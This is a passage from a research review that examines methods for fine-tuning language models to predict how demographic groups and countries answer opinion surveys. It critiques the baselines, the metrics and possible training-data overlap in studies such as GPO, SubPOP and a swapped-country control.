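On the real data, the average of the training groups would predict answers in OpinionQA less well than in an ordinary poll, because Santurkar and colleagues selected the questions for disagreement. But OpinionQA's groups overlap, which helps the average. If conservatives are the test group, the answers of a white Protestant conservative from the South may already be in the training data three times, through the person's other groups. The average therefore partly consists of the answers it is supposed to predict. Countries don't share respondents, so GlobalOpinionQA is a stricter test in this respect.

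Zhao and colleagues compare GPO with seven baselines, but none of them is the average of the training groups' answers. They raise a related idea when they discuss why the untuned Alpaca model beat the uniform guess on GlobalOpinionQA. One of their explanations is that the model may resemble the dataset's respondents in general, which would score better than a uniform distribution, but they don't measure how much better.

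This is a serious omission, because the average of the training groups might do better than most of the methods in the paper. GPO's three OpinionQA scores with Alpaca have a mean of 0.931. If the 7.1% margin held for Alpaca alone, in-context fine-tuning would have scored about 0.87. If the average scored higher than that, it would beat every baseline in the paper, and only GPO's lead over the average would be evidence that GPO adapts to particular groups.

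There is some evidence that GPO adapts to the group. For a question about concern over climate change, Zhao and colleagues show its forecasts for six groups, each based on 15 examples. GPO correctly raised its forecast for the first answer option when the examples came from Hindus, while its forecast for college graduates was more balanced, as their actual answers were. The network could identify the group only from the examples, so the difference between these forecasts must be group-specific. However, a recommender system would also make this kind of adjustment, and a few illustrations don't show how much accuracy it adds on average.

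It's also unclear how much the network relies on what the questions mean. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the average embedding with the last token's embedding, the score on OpinionQA fell from 0.946 to 0.903. The drop may mean that the network uses the questions' meaning, or only that the last token's embedding makes questions harder to tell apart. Replacing each embedding with a random code would be a better test. If the scores stayed the same, the network could not be using the questions' content.

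One could test GPO on new questions by withholding 100 of the 500 questions from every group during training. The network could still process them because it takes embeddings as input, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of questions. But it could not use other groups' answers to them. It would have to predict a group's position on immigration, for example, from that group's answers to 15 other questions. OpinionQA's questions come from 15 survey waves, so that is an average of one known answer per wave.

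GPO's original test does correspond to a practical problem. A pollster may have asked a small community only a few questions from a long survey that other groups have completed. The pollster can legitimately use the other groups' answers to predict the community's missing ones.

### Predicting individual people

Zhao and colleagues also applied GPO to individuals. They drew 100 participants at random from each of OpinionQA's 15 surveys and used each person's answers to 30 questions on the survey's topic. They trained the network on 40% of these people. For each remaining person, the network received 12 answers as context and predicted the other 18. Because each person chooses only one option, the team took the highest-scoring option as the forecast and measured how often it was correct.

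GPO with Alpaca-7B's embeddings was the most accurate of the methods across the 15 topics. The team tried fine-tuning a separate model for each person, but only for the gun survey, because doing so for about a thousand people would have taken too much computation. As another comparison, they gave the language model a description of each person's traits, such as income, religion and age.

This test is easier than it may sound because all 30 of a person's questions come from one topic, so 12 answers about guns should help a lot in predicting the other 18. The training participants had probably answered the same 18 questions. A useful baseline would therefore be each question's most popular answer among the training participants, but the paper's reference line is only the accuracy of random guessing. In Ziaei's study, always choosing the most popular answer was almost as accurate as two fine-tuned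 models.

### Later uses of the method

Later studies have reused GPO's network without making the questions harder. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained it by federated learning. To keep its answers private, each group trains its own copy of the network and shares only the weights, which a central server averages and sends back. They used the same countries as the original GPO study, 60% for training and 40% for evaluation, and describe no held-out questions. Their version scored about 4% higher on the evaluation countries than ordinary GPO training.

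The federated version also reached a stable loss in 634 rounds, compared with 1,180 epochs for the ordinary version, and Srewa and colleagues describe the federated version as 46% faster. But each round contained six local epochs, so the federated version needed about 3,800 passes over each group's data. This extra training might also explain its higher score.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) then used the networks to train Google's language model Gemma-2B-it. Gemma estimated how a typical group would answer each of 2,554 questions, such as whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. Each country's network compared this estimate with its own forecast for the country, and reinforcement learning adjusted Gemma to raise a combined score. The experiment's description mentions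 no held-out questions. More importantly, the reported alignment scores measure agreement with the networks' forecasts, not with the survey results, so Gemma scores higher when it repeats a network's mistake about a country.

*APPA* (2026) also uses federated training to align language models with many groups. It tests this with Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B on OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. It reports results on a held-out 20% of the data, but its main description of the experiments doesn't specify whether the split is by question, by group or by combinations of the two. The test questions would be new in the stronger sense only if the split withheld the same questions from every group.

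Group Distributional Preference Optimization, the subject of *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), is a different method from GPO despite the similar name. According to *A-IPO* (2025), it trains a language model to predict how beliefs are distributed within a group and then to write a response that fits one of them, whereas GPO trains a separate network to predict a new group's answers from examples.

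The closest thing to a test of GPO on new questions involves chatbot users instead of survey groups. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) used GPO as a baseline for predicting which of two chatbot responses a person prefers. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, and PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations with people around the world that focuses on values and controversial topics. The training and test sets contained different users. People wrote their own prompts, so most of the prompts were new as well. Chatbot Arena's 1,338 pairs of responses involved 1,170 different prompts.

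GPO did poorly under these conditions. It chose the preferred response 54 to 58% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 55 to 56% on PRISM, depending on which Llama model supplied the embeddings. Guessing would be right half the time. Untuned Llama models that judged which response was better scored 54 to 57% on Chatbot Arena and 52 to 54% on PRISM. On Chatbot Arena, the differences between GPO and these models were within the margin of error.

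Ryan and colleagues also trained a reward model, which predicts what people prefer, on the choices of many users without identifying the users. It reached 68 to 71% on Chatbot Arena and 62 to 64% on PRISM. This suggests that much of what is predictable about these choices is common to all users, although the reward model had far more training data. GPO had only 23 training users on Chatbot Arena, half of whom had given about seven preferences or fewer. Ryan and colleagues had also removed the pairs on which automated judges agreed, leaving the more difficult cases. The result is therefore weak evidence about how GPO would handle new survey questions, where it could learn from the pooled answers of thousands of respondents.

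## Does training on many subgroups carry over to new topics and new surveys?

GPO's network had probably already trained on other groups' answers to its test questions. Suh and colleagues avoid this problem by training one language model on survey answers from 22 American groups and testing it on questions left out of training for every group, so the model can't copy a similar group's answer. Some of the test questions come from a different pollster. The study, presented at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is probably the best evidence that survey training carries over to new questions, although its models are now old.

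### Data, prompt and loss

SubPOP's 3,229 training questions come from 53 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel, mostly from 2020 to 2023. The 22 groups are the same as in the OpinionQA subset: two regions, two education levels, men and women, four racial or ethnic groups, two income levels, two parties, three ideologies and five religious categories, including atheists. The team dropped questions that had more than ten options or depended on an earlier answer, and used GPT-4o to reword others that made no sense on their own.

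The test uses 500 questions from OpinionQA and 133 from the General Social Survey. The OpinionQA questions come from 14 Pew waves outside the training set, some of them on themes, such as guns, that no training wave is built around. The team screened the Pew questions for near-identical pairs. Most of OpinionQA's waves date from 2017 to 2019, so on these questions the model mostly has to infer earlier opinions from later ones. The General Social Survey comes from a different institution, and its questions are from 2022, within the training period. Neither set tests forecasts of future answers, which a pollster would want.

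The prompt identifies the group with a question that is already answered. For Southerners, it begins with a question about which part of the United States the respondent lives in, lists four regions and gives "South" as the answer. It then includes an instruction to keep previous answers in mind, followed by the survey question. The zero-shot baseline uses the same format, so any difference between it and the fine-tuned model comes from the training.

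The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier, in its "forward" direction, which weights each option by the share of people who chose it. The team chose this direction because it pushes the model to cover every common answer. The reverse direction would weight each option by the model's own probabilities, so the model could keep the loss fairly low by concentrating on one popular answer.

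A simpler alternative is the one-hot target, which puts 100% on the group's most popular answer and zero on the rest. For the invented group that answers 40 / 30 / 20 / 10, a model that learned this target perfectly would predict 100 / 0 / 0 / 0. Its normalized Wasserstein distance from the group would be (0.60 + 0.30 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.333, twice that of a uniform guess, even though the model correctly identified the most popular answer.

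The team compared several training targets on Llama-2-7B. Training on only each group's most common answer (one-hot) reduced the distance on OpinionQA from 0.173 to 0.163, while training on full distributions reduced it to 0.106. Repeating each answer in proportion to its frequency, which resembles what Zhao and colleagues did, gave 0.107 with 100 copies per question. The one-hot model learned from the same surveys which answer each group preferred, but it also became overconfident. Most of SubPOP's improvement on this measure therefore depends on learning how widely each group's answers vary.

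Modular Pluralism, another baseline in the study, shows the same difference between predicting a group's top answer and matching its full distribution of answers. It combines several models, each trained on text from a different community. Compared with zero-shot prompting, it cut the share of wrongly predicted top answers on OpinionQA from 72.7% to 55.6%. However, the distance between its predicted distributions and the actual ones was 0.285, far worse than the uniform guess.

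### Results on new questions

Suh and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, which are pretrained but have not had the later training that makes a chatbot. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance over all questions and groups.

| Base model (release) | OpinionQA, untuned | OpinionQA, tuned | Gap closed | General Social Survey, untuned | General Social Survey, tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
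| Llama-2-7B (July 2023) | 0.173 | 0.106 | 47% | 0.206 | 0.121 | 49% |
| Llama-2-13B (July 2023) | 0.170 | 0.102 | 49% | 0.196 | 0.113 | 51% |
| Mistral-7B (September 2023) | 0.153 | 0.096 | 47% | 0.187 | 0.115 | 47% |
| Llama-3-70B (April 2024) | 0.138 | 0.094 | 41% | 0.160 | 0.096 | 50% |

For comparison, the uniform guess scores 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey, and the resampling floor is 0.031 and 0.033.

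The "gap closed" columns apply the team's formula for relative improvement to these averages. It compares the reduction in distance with the largest reduction that sampling noise would allow:

(untuned − tuned) / (untuned − floor)

For Llama-2-7B on OpinionQA, this is (0.173 − 0.106) / (0.173 − 0.031) = 0.067 / 0.142, or 47%. The reduction is 39% of the starting distance. The paper reports a range of 32 to 46% for this percentage on OpinionQA, but the averages in its main table give 32 to 40%.

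The remaining error is large by a pollster's standards. The best result on OpinionQA is a normalized distance of 0.094, which on a four-option question is equivalent to moving 28% of respondents by one option. Sampling noise alone would be equivalent to moving about 9%. A forecast this rough might show which questions will split the public, but it couldn't replace a survey that is accurate to a few percentage points.

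The models closed at least as much of the gap on the General Social Survey as on Pew's questions, so they had learned more than the style of Pew's questions. But conventions that pollsters share, such as ordered scales on which few people choose the extremes, could carry over from one survey to the other.

The untuned Llama 2 models barely beat the uniform guess on either test, so they had much to gain from learning such conventions. Fine-tuning took them well past the uniform guess. In Jo's study, a single temperature brought an untuned model only to about 0.17. Flattening alone therefore probably can't account for SubPOP's result, although Suh and colleagues report no temperature baseline. A more informative baseline would be the same model trained on the same questions with the group names removed.

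The size of the gain is hard to interpret without the starting point. Llama-2-7B-chat, the chatbot version of the smallest model, put so much probability on single letters that it started at a distance of 0.308 on OpinionQA. Fine-tuning lowered this to 0.109, a much larger gain than the base version's, but the two versions ended almost level. On the General Social Survey the gap between them was wider, with the chat version at 0.148 and the base version at 0.121. The wording of the prompt also affects the distance. Llama-3-70B scored 0.138 when the prompt conveyed the group through an answered question and 0.209 when it instructed the model to answer as if it belonged to the group, a larger difference than the 0.044 gained from fine-tuning. Adding example answers to the prompt lowered the distance in only two of eight cases.

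Model size mattered less after training. Llama-3-70B led Llama-2-7B by 0.035 on OpinionQA before training and by 0.012 after. On the General Social Survey its lead shrank from 0.046 to 0.025, so the larger model kept more of its advantage on the unfamiliar survey. The team did not search for the best training settings for Llama-3-70B, so it may do better with different ones.

GPO's best OpinionQA score, converted to a distance, was 0.054, about half the distance any SubPOP model achieved on the same collection of 500 questions. The comparison is rough because the studies tested different groups and used different methods, but the difference is consistent with GPO probably having had access to other groups' answers.

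Fine-tuning also improved predictions on waves whose themes were missing from the training set. On the gun wave, Llama-2-7B's distance fell from 0.191 to 0.145, its smallest proportional improvement on any wave. The paper's wave-by-wave figures for Llama-3-70B are probably a copying error and shouldn't be used, because all 14 pairs of numbers also appear, in the same order, among the same model's results for demographic groups.

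### New groups and the group named in the prompt

Fine-tuning improved predictions for all 22 training groups. For Llama-2-7B, it closed 38 to 54% of the gap on OpinionQA, averaging 46.7%. Suh and colleagues attribute this evenness to the training set, which contains about the same number of questions for each group regardless of the group's size. Small groups are still harder to predict. The tuned model's distance was higher for Muslims (0.159) than for white respondents (0.097), partly because the survey's own figures for Muslims are noisier.

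The team then tested forecasts for groups that the training set doesn't name. For example, none of its 22 groups is defined by age. The questions were also new, so this test was harder than GPO's in both respects.

| Age group (none in training) | Floor | Untuned Llama-2-7B | Tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 0.023 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 54.9% |
| 30–49 | 0.014 | 0.151 | 0.093 | 42.3% |
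| 50–64 | 0.014 | 0.154 | 0.101 | 37.9% |
| 65 and over | 0.013 | 0.195 | 0.115 | 44.0% |

The average for the four age groups was 44.7%, only two points below the average for the training groups. It was 43.1% across a longer list of unseen groups, which includes Buddhists, Midwesterners and independents. The results were worst for people whose race the survey records as "other" (27.5%) and for Orthodox Christians (29.8%).

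This result has two possible explanations. The model may have learned in training to use the description of the respondent, and then applied what it knew from pretraining about young and old people. Or most of the gain may be general, in which case the model should predict new groups about as well as the groups it was trained on. A prompt with an irrelevant description, such as the day of the week the respondent was born, would show how much of the 44.7% a model can reach without any information about age.

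The team did test whether forecasts follow the group named in the prompt. For each pair of groups, they calculated

D(t, s) = average of W(P_t, Q_s) over all test questions

P_t is target group t's real response distribution, and Q_s is the model's forecast when the prompt names group s. If the named group had no effect on the forecast, Q_s would be the same for every s, and so would its distance from P_t. If the model uses the named group well, the distance should be smallest when s = t and grow as the named group becomes less like the target.

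Education levels are a good example because they have a natural order. In the real answers, people with similar levels of education agree more than people with very different ones. Llama-2-7B reproduced this pattern only after fine-tuning, and then roughly, for all six levels, even though the fine-tuning data covered only people without a high school diploma and college graduates. Naming postgraduates in the prompt therefore predicted college graduates' answers better than naming people who had not finished high school.

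This is good evidence that the tuned model responds to the group, and it rules out a purely general gain. It doesn't establish how large the group-specific part is, because a model that moved its forecasts only slightly in the right direction would produce the same pattern in a heat map. Education is a fairly easy case, since three of the four unseen levels lie between the two in training, so the model could interpolate. Age is a harder test because no age group was in training, and the team reports that the pattern of disagreement between age groups resembled the real one. The same held for party and ideology. For race, the model did poorly on the "other" category, perhaps because people in it have little in common.

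### How much would more data help?

Suh and colleagues trained the three smaller models on random samples of the training set to see how performance depends on the amount of data. A quarter of the data, or roughly a thousand questions' worth, was enough for 72 to 78% of the total improvement. This would make sense if the models quickly learn how survey answers are distributed and then learn more slowly about particular subjects and groups, but many other learning tasks have similar curves.

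The distances kept falling as the team added data, and on a graph with logarithmic axes they lay close to a straight line. Extending the line, the team estimates that Mistral-7B would reach a distance of 0.07 with 25 times as much data. The implied curve is

distance ≈ 0.096 × n^(−0.098)

where n is the amount of data as a multiple of SubPOP's training set. Each doubling lowers the distance by about 6.6%. At n = 0.25, the formula gives 0.110, or about 75% of Mistral's total gain, which fits the reported range.

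Progress at this rate would require much more data. Pew runs about 20 of these surveys a year, so it would need more than 60 years to collect 25 times the current 53 waves, though researchers could add data from other pollsters. On the same curve, reaching the floor of 0.031 would take more than ten thousand times the current data. This extrapolation is uncertain because the largest sample tested is only four times the size of the smallest.

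It is also unclear whether the team built the curve by sampling whole questions or pairs of one question and one group. If it sampled pairs, a quarter of the data would still contain almost every question, with answers from five or six groups each. The early plateau would then mean that extra groups add little for a question the model has already seen, though new questions might add much more.

### Newer models and other tests

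Suh and colleagues end by asking why their models do well on groups and questions that weren't in the training data, and when the models would fail. They also leave open whether the approach works for combinations of traits, such as young Hispanic Republicans, and for opinions that change over time.

The age of SubPOP's four models is another source of doubt. By late 2026, the newest was about two and a half years old and the Llama 2 models were more than three. No study appears to have repeated SubPOP's full test on a large model from 2025 or 2026. The gains may not carry over unchanged, because current models make different errors before any survey training.

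*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gives untuned models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and compares the simulated public with the real one. The gap between the parties was 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as in the real data, and GPT-6.1-Sol exaggerated it most. The standard deviation of that model's answers within each party was only 41% of the real figure. Llama-2-7B had largely failed to adjust its forecasts to the named group in the right way, whereas these models adjust too strongly. Fine-tuning them on survey data might help mainly by making their predictions for different groups more alike, the opposite of what SubPOP's training did for Llama 2.

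*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered prospective study, supports the view that survey training improves the spread of a model's answers more than its predictions of which answers are popular. The study compared an untuned model with two fine-tuned ones on 22 questions about matters such as public transit and vacant lots. The untuned model ranked the questions by average answer about as well as the tuned ones did, with a rank correlation of 0.71 against 0.69 and 0.64. With only 22 questions, these differences mean little. The tuned models were better at predicting which questions would divide people (0.44 and 0.43 against 0.31), and the average variance of their answers was 0.09, close to the real 0.10 and well above the untuned model's 0.06. Even so, the differences between the tuned models' answers and the real ones were statistically significant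 on at least 21 of the 22 questions.

In Ziaei's study, training narrowed the spread of answers much more for some countries than for others. The tuned Tulu 3 kept 70 to 87% of the human spread for the wealthy Western countries but only 11% for Nigeria. SubPOP's gains were much more even across groups, perhaps because it trains on full distributions, but all of its groups are American.

The nearest thing to an independent replication gave a poor result. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, a newer but very small model, using SubPOP's released data and training recipe. They tested it on four World Values Survey questions about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. The test groups were 687 combinations of country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, from five countries.

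The team's accuracy score is one minus the average normalized Wasserstein distance. The score fell slightly after SubPOP training, when it should have risen. The drop was 0.006 or 0.007, depending on whether the team used the model's probabilities or sampled full answers. On religious attendance and trust, the tuned model scored between 0.54 and 0.80. Predicting the survey's overall average for every group would have scored at least 0.848 on each of the four questions.

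The team also checked whether the model placed the differences between the right groups. For every pair of groups, they measured how far apart the answers were in the survey and in the model's forecasts, then correlated the two sets of distances. A score of 1 means the model has the pattern of similarities right, and 0 means it has recovered none of it. The median score was 0.055 before SubPOP training and 0.032 after. Training also made the forecasts for different groups more alike, reducing the typical distance between them from a little over half the real distance to about a quarter.

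da Silva and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that training on subgroups fails in general. The model learned about American groups defined by one trait and then had to forecast groups defined by seven, mostly in other countries. The combined score for accuracy, variation and pattern did improve for religious attendance, the subject with the most related questions in SubPOP's training set. A model with two billion parameters may also know too little about Germany or Mexico to make use of the prompt. But combinations of traits are one of the cases that Suh and colleagues leave open, and here the training did not help with them.

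Other evidence on newer models is limited. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning improved results on out-of-distribution test data for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Sailor2-8B, all from 2024. It treats each subgroup's most popular answer as the correct one, so its results don't show whether the models match how answers are distributed within a subgroup.

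Fine-tuning may not be necessary when some of a population's answers are known. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) prompt an unchanged language model to take on many profiles. They then use regression to find a weighted mix of profiles whose answers match the population's known answers, and apply the same mix to other questions from the same survey. They report results competitive with a model fine-tuned on survey data, using less than 3% as much training data. However, their method needs some answers from the target population, whereas a SubPOP model can forecast a group's answers from the group's name alone.

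## How much of the improvement is specific to the group?

Fine-tuning on a group's survey answers can improve a model's forecasts of the group's answers to new questions even if the model learns nothing more about the group. The model may have stopped favouring certain answer letters, learned how survey answers are usually spread, or become less overconfident, which temperature scaling can also achieve. These general gains would improve forecasts for Nigeria about as much as for Japan.

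Researchers can estimate how much of the improvement is specific to the group by naming the wrong group in the prompt and measuring how much accuracy drops. Cao and colleagues ran this control on models fine-tuned on survey answers from 46 countries. Most of the improvement on new questions remained when the prompt named the wrong country, though the share that remained varied a lot between models.

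### Letter bias

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 untuned models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions ask about facts such as sex, health insurance and employment. The team presented the options in many different orders, always labelled A, B, C and so on, and calculated

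A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

P(A) is the model's average probability for the letter A over all the orders, and k is the number of options. Each answer appears next to the letter A equally often, so a model whose answers depended only on the content would score zero. All 43 models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in chatbots as in base models. GPT-2 could appear to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population depending on the order of the two options in the question about sex.

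An invented example shows how much a model could gain by losing this bias. Suppose a model always puts 70% on A and 10% on each of the other three letters. For a group whose answers split 40% / 30% / 20% / 10% from A to D, its normalized Wasserstein distance is 0.133. If the questionnaire lists the same answers in reverse, the distance is 0.467, so the average over the two orders is 0.300. A uniform guess scores 0.167 in either order. If the model learned only to ignore the letters and guess uniformly, its average error would fall by 44%.

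When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over the different orders, the base models' answers were nearly uniform on every question. This was true both for sex, where the census split is almost even, and for whether someone had given birth in the past year, where most people in the census say no. Chatbots' answers varied more from question to question, but usually came no closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were still nearer to uniform than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

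A model that gives every group the same forecast can seem to represent some groups better than others. A uniform forecast has a distance of 0.05 from a group that answers 30 / 25 / 25 / 20 and 0.30 from one that answers 60 / 25 / 10 / 5. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in Pew and World Values Survey data. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were most aligned with poorer people, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Within their categories, these are the groups whose answers are closest to uniform. A model's relative accuracy across groups is therefore weak evidence of what it knows about each one. The swapped-group control avoids this problem because it changes only the group named in the prompt and keeps the question and the real answers the same.

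### The swapped-country test

Cao and colleagues split the questions in the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey by topic. They trained on answers from 46 countries to 150 questions on topics such as social values, trust, corruption, migration and science. The 61 test questions are all about politics, with 36 on political interest and participation and 25 on political culture and regimes. They used the 35 questions on religion and ethics only for validation, and the results don't include scores for them. The test of new topics therefore can't show whether a model trained on other subjects predicts a country's moral views.

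The remaining countries form two test sets, one of eight African countries and one of eleven countries with medium GDP, such as Malaysia, Greece and Peru. Nigeria and Morocco are in both.

Each prompt asks how someone from a particular country would answer, and the training loss is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that Suh and colleagues used. Four of the seven models are two sizes of Vicuna 1.5, a chatbot built on Llama 2 in 2023, and the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3-8B, from 2024. The other three are Qwen models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model in 2025 ("Distil-Qwen" below).

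As a control, the team replaced the country in each test prompt with another drawn at random from the survey, but still scored the forecast against the original country's answers. The table shows 1−JSD (higher is better) on the new political questions for the 46 training countries. The general gain is the improvement that remains when the prompt names the wrong country, and the country-specific gain is the additional improvement when it names the right one.

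| Model | Untuned | Tuned, wrong country | Tuned, right country | General gain | Country-specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.732 | 0.754 | 0.766 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.738 | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 0.749 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 | 0.171 | 0.021 |
| Distil-Qwen-7B | 0.583 | 0.747 | 0.756 | 0.164 | 0.009 |
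| Distil-Qwen-14B | 0.654 | 0.751 | 0.777 | 0.097 | 0.026 |
| Distil-Qwen-32B | 0.658 | 0.776 | 0.800 | 0.118 | 0.024 |

The country-specific gain is small for every model, between 0.009 and 0.026, while the general gain ranges from 0.007 to 0.171. The country-specific share of the improvement therefore depends mostly on how badly the untuned model did. That share is 11% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 67% for the base version, although both scored 0.756 after training when the prompt named the wrong country. The Instruct version improved much more mostly because it started with a worse score.

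The high country-specific share for the Llama base model also depends on the measure. Its Wasserstein distance fell from 0.097 to 0.084 with the wrong country and to 0.081 with the right one, so only about 19% of the improvement was country-specific. On this measure, roughly three quarters or more of the improvement was general for all seven models.

The models had some country-specific accuracy before fine-tuning. Swapping the country lowered the score of the untuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.011, about half the 0.021 drop for the tuned version. Across the seven models, the average drop grew from 0.004 before fine-tuning to 0.018 after, so fine-tuning made forecasts depend more on the country. Cao and colleagues give no margins of error for these small differences. But the tuned models scored higher with the right country in all 35 combinations of model and test set, which would be unlikely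 if the country made no difference.

Shuffling the answer options lowered the tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the same political questions from 0.777 to 0.753, a slightly larger drop than with the wrong country. The drop is small compared with the total gain from fine-tuning, so Cao and colleagues conclude that the order of the options isn't a major concern. But it is not small compared with the part of that gain that is specific to the country.

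Shuffling could also cause the drop without any letter bias, because it breaks up ordered scales. A model that has learned how answers usually spread from "very interested" to "not at all interested" can no longer use that pattern. On trained questions in the African countries, shuffling worsened the model's result by 0.061, perhaps because the model had also learned which answer positions were popular on those questions.

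### Known questions in new countries

Naming the right country helped more when the model had trained on the question. In the eight African countries, none of which was in the training set, it added between 0.017 and 0.055 on trained questions, and 0.036 on average. On new political questions in the same countries, it added an average of 0.020.

This makes sense because a model can use other countries' answers to a question it was trained on. Egypt was not in the training set, for example, but Jordan, Iraq and Lebanon were, so a model could use their answers to a question about trust to predict a similar answer for Egypt. For a new question about elections, it would have to infer Egyptians' views from answers on other subjects or from its pretraining. But the two sets of questions also differ in topic. If countries disagree less about the political questions than about the training questions,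 naming the right country would help less, even if the model had learned each country's views on both sets equally well.

Cao and colleagues say that new questions tend to be harder than new countries for every model. In their table, all seven models had worse 1−JSD scores on new questions in known countries than on trained questions in new countries. Within the new countries, though, five of the six 1−JSD scores for the Distil-Qwen models were higher on new questions than on trained ones. Distil-Qwen-14B, for example, scored 0.827 on new questions in the African countries and 0.816 on trained ones. On Wasserstein distance, all six Distil-Qwen results were worse on new questions. The claim therefore holds for the Vicuna and Llama models, but for the Distil-Qwen models it depends on the measure and the comparison.

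The study's summary of the swapped-country control is harder to reconcile with its table. Cao and colleagues report that naming the wrong country lowered the average score by 16.7% for the tuned models and 3.7% for the untuned models. In the table, the tuned models' scores, averaged over all five test sets, fell by 0.015 to 0.037. Their mean drop was 0.026, or about 3%, and the untuned models' was 0.005, or less than 1%. The team may have added up the seven models' drops instead of averaging them, since the sums are 0.185 for the tuned models and 0.036 for the untuned ones. The tuned models' scores did fall more, but the effect is about a fifth of the reported size.

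### What a wrong label does to the comparison

Even the small country-specific gain may overestimate how much a model gains from knowing the country. A wrong country name can mislead the model, so its forecast may be worse than if no country were named. If a model that has learned real national differences is given the label "Egypt" when forecasting Dutch answers, its forecast worsens by more than the right label would have improved it.

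A short calculation shows how large this effect can be. For one answer option, let V be the variance of the real differences between countries and A the variance of the model's adjustments when the prompt names different countries. C is the covariance between the two, which is high when the model moves its forecast in the right direction for each country. Apart from an error in the average forecast, which adds the same amount to all three, the mean squared errors are

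right country: V + A − 2C

random wrong country: V + A

no adjustment for the country: V

Swapping the country therefore raises the error by 2C, while naming the right country lowers it by only 2C − A compared with a country-blind forecast. If the model reproduced the national differences perfectly, A and C would both equal V. The swap would then raise the error by 2V and the benefit would be V, so the control would overstate the benefit by a factor of two. If the adjustments were large and only loosely related to the real differences, A could exceed 2C. Naming the right country would then make the forecast worse than naming none, even though the control still showed an advantage for the right country. Cao and colleagues' measures aren't squared errors, so the formulas are only a guide to their results.

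Evidence from untuned models suggests that giving a model the wrong demographic profile is worse than giving it none. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) asked eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to answer for real survey respondents. Each prompt contained eight of the person's earlier answers, along with the person's own demographic profile, a random other person's profile, or no profile. They then counted how many of the clear differences between groups in the real data (at least five percentage points and statistically distinguishable from zero) the models reproduced. On Pew questions about economic inequality, the median model reproduced 41.8% with the right profile, 22.6% with no profile and 11.6% with the wrong one. The right profile's advantage is therefore 30 points over the wrong profile, but only 19 over no profile.

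The wrong profile made predictions worse because the models based their answers on it. In the real survey, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. When the prompts contained random profiles, the median model's answers differed by 51 points between profiles with these two income ranges, but by only 2 points between people whose real incomes fell in them.

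The open models' estimates for the whole population were about as accurate with a wrong profile as with the right one. When the prompts contained no earlier answers, either profile brought the estimates 8 to 10 points closer to the survey than no profile did. A gain that seems to come from demographic information can therefore occur even when that information describes the wrong group, at least for untuned models. GPT-6.1 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, was an exception. When its prompts contained earlier answers, a random profile improved its estimates only a third as much as the right profile did.

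For new questions, the clearest comparison would be with a model fine-tuned on the same data but never given the country, which Cao and colleagues don't include. They report a baseline that ignores the country, using the average of the training countries' answers for trained questions and what they call a uniform random distribution for new ones. Its scores, about 0.51 and 0.36, are implausibly low. A uniform guess would score about 0.89 for Andorra's answers on political interest, which were 15%, 29%, 28% and 28%. On trained questions, the average of 46 countries should do at least roughly as well as a tuned model given the wrong country, which scored between 0.76 and 0.84. Either the baseline differs from its description or the figures contain an error, so they can't show whether fine-tuning beats a forecast that ignores the country.

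### Groups that come out too alike

Cao and colleagues also measured how much the forecasts for the new questions differed between countries. Before training, the Llama base model gave almost the same forecast for every country. Fine-tuning made its forecasts vary slightly more. The Instruct version started with much more variation and lost some of it in training, so the two models ended up with similar variation. Both models' forecasts still varied less between countries than the survey answers did.

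The team interprets this convergence as greater sensitivity to national differences. That interpretation fits the base model, but the Instruct model's forecasts became less varied while its accuracy improved. The variation in its early forecasts was probably mostly noise, since naming the right country had improved its score by only 0.011. In the formulas above, training may have lowered A and raised C.

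Reduced variation can be reasonable in a forecast. A forecaster who is unsure how Kenya differs from the average should predict a smaller difference than the likely real one, because a large guess in the wrong direction produces a large error. But this makes the forecasts misleading for anyone who wants to know how far groups disagree. Training can also reduce variation too much. In da Silva and colleagues' replication of SubPOP, it made the forecasts for different groups more alike without improving their accuracy.

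Wang and colleagues measured this flattening in untuned models. Even with the right profiles, the median model predicted differences between groups that were about a fifth of their real size. A statistical model given the same information and fitted to other respondents' answers to the same questions predicted differences that were 74% of their real size on the Pew survey and 55% on a survey about national identity. The information in the prompts supported much larger differences than the language models produced, so caution alone doesn't explain the flattening.

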